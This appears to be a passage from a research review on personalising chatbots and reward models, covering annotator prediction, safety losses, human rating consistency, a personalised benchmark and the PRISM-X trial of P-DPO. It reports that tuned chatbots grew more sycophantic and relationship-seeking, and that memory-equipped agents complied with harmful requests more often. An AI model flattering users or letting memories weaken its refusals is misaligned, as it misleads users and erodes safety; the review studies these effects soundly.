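After 100 comparisons from a new user, GPO matched the 85% scored by an individual model trained on the full dataset. However, with only 30 comparisons it already did better on new users than on the users it had trained on, for whom it never exceeded 81%, so the new users may have been easier to predict. They were also perfectly consistent, so each comparison revealed more about them than it would about a real person.

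A few examples reveal much less about real annotators. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models predicted how individual annotators would label responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. With eight examples from the same annotator, accuracy was 50.1% for harmlessness and 52.5% for helpfulness, compared with 46.0% and 48.3% with examples from other annotators. Using the annotator's own examples therefore raised accuracy by only about four points, and on harmlessness a single example gave no advantage.

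The consensus of three annotators did far better, matching individuals 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness. But the consensus includes the individual's own label, so even if all three chose at random among three labels, it would match each of them 71% of the time on items where at least two agreed.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

A reward model trained to predict someone's tastes may get worse at recognising safe or correct answers. Dong and colleagues checked for this with RewardBench, a set of response pairs for which the better response is known. They call any such decline a "personalisation tax".

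| Training data | Safety, pooled | Safety, individual | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ready-made model) | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

The paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but the largest losses in the table for individual models are 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Their only 20-point drop was on ordinary chat, where P-SOUPS training lowered accuracy from 96% to 76%.

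The pooled model lost more than the individual models in every comparison in the table. So the loss comes mainly from training on these data, not from personalising. The drop on P-SOUPS may be so large because the users' labels contradict each other, so pooled training changes the network a lot without teaching it anything. These scores describe reward models and don't show how safe a chatbot trained with those models would be.

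Developers can instead personalise by adding information about the user to a chatbot's prompt. This makes the effect of personalising easier to isolate, because the model itself stays the same. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles of users, memories of past conversations, or both. On questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking, such as school maths problems, accuracy fell most when the prompt included a profile. The models also agreed with users too readily and left out options they would have found useful.

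*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that even the strongest of 14 models got 5% of previously correct answers wrong when it had to consider a user's preferences. Smaller models could get more than 20% wrong. These figures overstate the net loss because they leave out answers that changed from wrong to right. Asking the same question twice without personalising would also change some answers.

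Harmless memories can weaken safety too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories, agents with memories of a user complied with harmful requests more often than agents without them. The effect was largest for systems that store detailed episodes and smallest for one that stores more abstract notes. In contrast, *CASTLE* (2026) found that student profiles raised safety scores for every model it analysed. That benchmark tests whether an answer is safe for a particular student, so the profile contains information the model needs, which it would not for a maths problem.

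### How consistent real people are

The most direct measurement of real people's consistency is small. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. The responses answered questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. (They could also answer "about the same", which counts as a change, so forced choices might look more stable.)

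If that rate held more widely, the best possible personal model would predict between 68% and 80% of choices. It would predict 68% if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 80% if every choice has the same 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference. Both figures are well below the 90% upper limit that Dong and colleagues suggest. But the rate comes from 75 comparisons, which gives it a standard error of more than 5 points, and with only ten people the real uncertainty is larger.

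Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM's existing ratings. They found 44 cases in which a participant rated the same model's identical responses to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart, out of 100. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

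These cases show that some ratings contain almost no information about what the person wants. They don't show how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and don't say how many identical responses received similar scores. Scores differed by that much in 20% of 683 identical or nearly identical pairs, which is the closest the paper comes to a base rate.

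The paper also reports that the median participant scored 56% of similar pairs at least 15 points apart, a much higher figure. That figure probably includes different answers to the same prompt, and scoring those differently is not inconsistent. PRISM conversations begin with the participant rating up to four models' answers, and 8,011 conversations with four answers each would produce about 48,000 pairs with matching prompts. This is close to the number of pairs in the paper's check at the same similarity threshold, about 44,000.

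The 44 cases are open to a similar doubt. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same model side by side, so some of the identical responses may have been on screen together instead of on separate occasions. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the participant never moved the slider.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences people had made up on the spot. They based this on the content, since nobody can observe what a rater was thinking. Eighteen cases involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four involved contested values. The sample therefore provides very little evidence about whether people's views on politics or ethics are stable enough for personalisation. It also doesn't show how often raters would choose a different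 response, because someone can score two responses 20 points lower on a bad day and still prefer the same one.

A different experiment suggests that people don't remember their choices well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed only the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. In 91% of these trials, they didn't object. Because they didn't see both responses at that stage, the experiment doesn't show that they would choose differently if they compared the two again.

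Wu also trained reward models with some labels randomly swapped. Swapping 10% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, although the reward gaps shrank more noticeably. Which pairs were swapped mattered more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People are also least consistent on close pairs, but at worst they would reverse about half of them, so the damage in practice should be smaller.

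### A benchmark for personalised reward models

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right answer depends on what a particular user wants. They started with questions from 2,830 users. Each question came with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover, along with the user's earlier questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it gives the first answer a higher score.

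Human raters confirmed that the two answers differed mainly on the user's points, where the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5. General quality was not quite equal, since the chosen answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

Among the leading models at the time, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% across the three subject areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 65% to 71%. Gemini had written the answers, which may have helped it. When it also received the list of points, it scored 98% to 99%.

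None of the models in the main comparison received any information about the user, so the scores mostly measure how often what a user wants matches what makes a good answer in general. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of 150 common function words scored 61% to 65%. Each question belongs to one user, so the benchmark never contains two people who want opposite answers to the same question, and a good enough pooled model could score very highly on it.

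Adding the user's raw history to a model's prompt lowered its accuracy. Using a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely points restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on other people's comparisons, with and without a user profile. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, the profile helped in 12 of 15 tests. With a three-billion-parameter model, results were mixed, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without the profile scored highest in all three subject areas, at 69% to 71%.

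Ma and colleagues then tested whether a high score on the benchmark predicts better chatbot answers. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Another model graded the answers against each user's points.

The rank correlation between benchmark scores and these grades was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. With six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper defends its rankings on the grounds that each model's accuracy is based on roughly a thousand comparisons per subject. That makes each score precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

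One model accounts for most of the mismatch. The smallest InternLM2 reward model came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The training results are also unstable, because Ma and colleagues trained the policies without a KL penalty. Two of the six trained policies ended up with lower average grades than the untrained model, and one scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another. Repeating the reinforcement learning with new seeds could therefore easily change the ranking.

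## A trial in which people judged models trained on their own preferences

Nearly all the evidence on personalising so far comes from the accuracy of reward models or from language models acting as judges. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people instead. Two years after 1,500 people rated chatbots for PRISM, 530 of them returned, and each talked to a chatbot trained on their own earlier ratings and to three others. They preferred their own chatbot to the untuned model, but hardly more than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

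### A learned prefix for each user

The personal chatbot uses P-DPO, a personalised version of direct preference optimisation that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it. P-DPO puts a prefix of a few extra vectors in front of the prompt. Training sets the values of these vectors, which don't stand for any words and differ between users, so one network can answer the same prompt differently for different people.

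In the version Kirk and colleagues used, a prefix contains ten vectors. The model learns ten shared prefixes $V_1,\dots,V_{10}$, and user $u$'s own prefix is a weighted mix of them:

$$e_u=\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_{uk}V_k.$$

Each vector has 4,096 entries, so a prefix contains 40,960 numbers, but only the ten weights are specific to the user. The model uses a generic prefix $e_0$ for people it has no information about.

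Suppose user $u$ chose response $y_w$ over $y_l$. As in ordinary DPO, the policy implies a reward gap between the two, except that the gap now depends on the prefix:

$$g_u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,e_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,e_u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Writing $g_0$ for the same gap with the generic prefix, the loss for this comparison is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(g_u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g_0).$$

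The $g_u$ term trains the model to predict the choice given who made it, and the $g_0$ term trains it to predict the same choice without that information. With $\alpha=0$, only the generic term remains and the method is ordinary DPO on pooled data. Kirk and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If someone picks a short answer that most people would reject, other people's choices keep pushing $g_0$ away from this person's preference. The model can then lower the loss only by making $e_u$ work differently from $e_0$.

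Li and colleagues tested this on ten Reddit summary raters, replacing their real choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. P-DPO's implied rewards predicted 91% of the choices, compared with 59% for pooled DPO, and for the three who liked short summaries the model wrote nothing at all, which is the logical optimum. (In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) had used the raters' real choices and also reported a gain.)

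They also tested P-DPO on PRISM, with GPT-4o simulating 20 participants. On 76 prompts, three versions of P-DPO won 62% to 66% of comparisons with pooled DPO. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. The standard error is more than 5 points. A version that didn't receive the participants' written profiles won 51% with the same 20 simulated people and 65% with a set of 70.

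### Four chatbots, four conversations

Kirk and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, and trained the pooled and personal models with the same settings.

| Chatbot | Training on PRISM ratings | Information about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None |
| Prompted | None | A written description in the prompt |
| Pooled | DPO | None |
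| Personal | P-DPO | The user's learned prefix |

For the prompted chatbot, the team randomly assigned each participant to a Llama model with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. The description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a preference profile written by GPT-4o.

The participants, who came from 52 countries, returned in September 2025. Each had four sets of conversations: about anything, about their values, about something controversial and about their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had included all but the last. In each set, the participant wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each of the four chatbots and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The chatbots had anonymous labels and random positions, and were instructed to answer in about 50 words.

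### Personal against pooled tuning

In the opening choice, participants picked the personal chatbot 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%, compared with 25% each if they had chosen at random. The next table shows win rates for each pair after the full conversations, with 95% intervals. The win rates come from a Plackett–Luce model of the rankings.

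| Comparison | Win rate of the first chatbot | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal against pooled | 51% (49 to 53) | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.8) |
| Personal against original | 59% (57 to 60) | 5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
| Pooled against original | 58% (56 to 60) | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) |
| Personal against prompted | 65% (63 to 67) | 9.4 (8.1 to 10.7) |
| Pooled against prompted | 64% (62 to 66) | 7.9 (6.6 to 9.3) |
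| Original against prompted | 57% (55 to 59) | 3.6 (2.3 to 4.9) |

The pooled model achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain over the original in ratings, and nearly all of it in rankings. Other measures also slightly favour the personal model over the pooled one. Its odds of being the opening choice were 1.12 times the pooled model's (1.00 to 1.25), and its odds of ranking first were 1.06 times as high (0.95 to 1.18). Participants said they would pay ten cents a week more for it. These measures don't independently confirm the difference, because they come from the same people judging the same conversations.

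Participants could barely tell which model had learned from their own ratings. When asked how likely each model was to know their preferences, they scored the personal model only 1.5 points above the pooled one, but they scored the pooled model, which had no information about them, 5.5 points above the original. In the opening round, participants' favourite response was also the one they thought most personalised 79% of the time.

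These results also show why the baseline matters. Shenfeld and colleagues had volunteers compare personalised answers with GPT-4o's default answers, not with a pooled model's. If Kirk and colleagues had left out the pooled model, their 59% win rate against the original model would have looked like a benefit of personalising.

The prompted chatbot scored poorly mostly because of its larger version. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 6 points lower than the 8-billion one, which came within about a point of the original. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the prompted versions minimal, which doesn't fit these figures. They caution that they hadn't optimised the prompts and that frontier models probably use a profile better.

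### How certain the small gain is

About 6.7% of conversations contained a failed response, usually because no processor was available, and the pooled model had more of these failures than the others. A failure on the opening turn lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points, so the personal model's lead depends heavily on how the analysis treats failures.

| Treatment of failures | Personal minus pooled, in rating points |
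|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 |
| Adjust for any failure | 2.9 |
| Adjust separately for opening and later failures | 1.5 |
| Drop the affected conversations | 0.9 |
| Drop every set of four that contains a failure | 0.7 |
| Drop every participant who saw a failure | 0.4 |

Kirk and colleagues chose the separate adjustment because it fitted the full dataset best. But the failures were mostly due to hardware rather than what the models learned, and dropping every affected set of four is a simpler way to compare the models fairly. The 95% interval for the personal model's lead over the pooled one in ratings would then run from roughly −0.7 to 2.1 points, so the lead would no longer be significant. Kirk and colleagues describe their main findings as robust to this decision, which is true of the tuned models' lead over the original but not of this result. The 51% win rate already excludes sets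 with failures.

Each participant also supplied 16 ratings, which aren't independent. The analysis estimates a separate average for each person (a random intercept), which accounts for people who rate everything highly but not for people who consistently prefer one chatbot. If a person's four personal-minus-pooled gaps have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error of the average gap rises from 0.68 to 0.77 points, and the 1.5-point lead is no longer significant. Ratings from the same set of conversations may also be correlated, which could raise or lower the standard error. For opening choices and first places, Kirk and colleagues used standard errors clustered by participant, which account for correlation within each person's responses.

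The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the trial appears to compare one personal model with one pooled model, and its intervals leave out variation between training runs. Training with another seed could easily make the gap in ratings one point larger or smaller, enough to double the personal model's lead or erase it.

### Longer and more flattering answers

Tuning changed the chatbots' style. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned chatbots scored 0.50 higher than the original and prompted ones on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They also wrote 297 more characters per conversation.

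These figures overstate the effect of tuning because the untuned comparison group includes the prompted chatbot, which scored lowest on all three traits and wrote the shortest opening responses. The tuned models' opening responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original and 262 for the prompted chatbot. The increase over the original is therefore 49 characters, while the paper reports 71 for tuned against untuned chatbots.

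People gave higher ratings for all of these changes. The table shows each increase multiplied by the number of rating points associated with it when Kirk and colleagues held the other features constant.

| Feature | Increase in tuned models | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length | 297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
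| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points, most of the 6.9-point difference in average rating between the tuned and untuned chatbots. They are only a rough guide because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that specificity, which users have good reason to want, mattered more than sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined. Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery and emotional closeness could harm people over months of use. Their trial lasted under an hour, which is too short to show whether that happens.

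Adjusting for length removes much of the tuned models' advantage over the original model. Opening choices and first places appear here as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Personal | Personal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Ranked first | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating points | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

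The length adjustment is most reliable for the opening choice, because after that people may write more to a chatbot they already like and so receive more text from it. In the opening choice, length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's advantage and about two thirds of the personal model's.

Kirk and colleagues take the advantage the personal model keeps after the adjustment for length as a sign that personalising does more than make responses longer. But the pooled model also keeps an advantage on two of the three measures, and the two models now have the same odds of ranking first. In ratings, the adjustment cuts the personal model's lead over the pooled one from 1.5 points to 0.7.

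### GPT-4o in place of the participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements about their values and preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In another, it talked with the chatbots itself before ranking them.

Both versions gave overall scores that correlated closely with the human ones (0.99 and 0.98). But each correlation is based on only four chatbots, and the version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals.

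| Prediction | Names the person's favourite | Orders a pair as the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 50% |
| Same overall order for everyone | about 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The second row follows from the human win rates and is a harder baseline to beat than guessing. Someone who knew only that people on average rank the personal chatbot first, then the pooled, original and prompted ones, would order more pairs correctly than GPT-4o did after its own conversations. When GPT-4o read the person's real conversations, its agreement was only two points above that baseline.

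The last row measures how well participants' rankings agreed with the ratings they gave just afterwards. People would probably agree with themselves less after a few days, so the row is a generous estimate of their consistency.

GPT-4o was also far more sensitive than people to a chatbot's position. After its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. Because the positions were random, this bias averages out over 1,855 sets of conversations, so the overall ranking can be right even if many individual rankings are wrong.

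In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o's messages were also more polished, more flattering and more similar to one another than people's, and it avoided subjects such as abortion and immigration. When real people wrote more sycophantic messages, the replies that followed tended to be more sycophantic too, but when GPT-4o played the user, they tended to be less sycophantic. A simulation could therefore miss a chatbot's tendency to become more flattering as a real conversation goes on.

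When an experiment's designers decide what each simulated user wants, as in P-SOUPS, the experiment can test whether a method learns those preferences. But when a language model stands in for a particular person, as in Li and colleagues' test on PRISM, its choices are weak evidence of what that person would choose.

Li and colleagues found win rates of 62% to 66% for personal over pooled tuning, compared with 51% when people judged. Simulation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In Kirk and colleagues' own simulation, GPT-4o's overall scores after its own conversations were close enough to the human scores to imply a win rate of at most about 54%. Li and colleagues' small sample, their treatment of ties and the written profiles they gave to both models could account for some of the difference.

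### Why personalising added so little

The personal model may have had too little data from each person. PRISM contains about 18 conversation turns per participant, whereas the simulated raters whose length preferences P-DPO learned well had each supplied about 2,300 comparisons. Training also made only one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00005. If each turn provided one comparison, training took about 850 steps, in which a standard optimiser such as Adam would move a user's weights by a few hundredths at most. The prefixes may therefore have contained very little information about their users, but the paper doesn't report how much the weights differed between people after training.

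People's preferences may also have changed. Between the two studies, the share of participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for an ideal chatbot that each had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. That is a lenient test, since Wu found that people rarely object when told they picked a response they had in fact rejected. Someone can also keep the same general principles while their taste in answers changes. Scoring both models on ratings held back from 2023 would show whether personalising had helped more at the time.

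Another method or a larger model might do better, because the trial tested only one form of P-DPO on one eight-billion-parameter model. The answers were also only about 50 words long, which left little room for tailoring.

There may be little to gain from training a model on a person's own preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model already adapts to people through their prompts, because the subjects they raise and the way they write reveal something about what they want. Shared preferences also seem to have mattered a great deal, since training on ratings from people all over the world improved the chatbot for the average participant.

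Eldagla and colleagues' experiment on PRISM involved no two-year gap and no generated text, yet it also produced a null result, so changed preferences and the small chatbot are less likely to be the whole explanation. They found the same on Community Alignment, where each person supplied far more data, which is some evidence against a simple shortage of comparisons. The most likely explanation is that most people's stable differences are small, or that current models represent them poorly.

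A more direct test would repeat Eldagla and colleagues' swap between users. Each participant would talk to the personal model twice, once with their own prefix and once with a stranger's. Both conversations would use the same trained network, so chance differences in training couldn't give either one an advantage.
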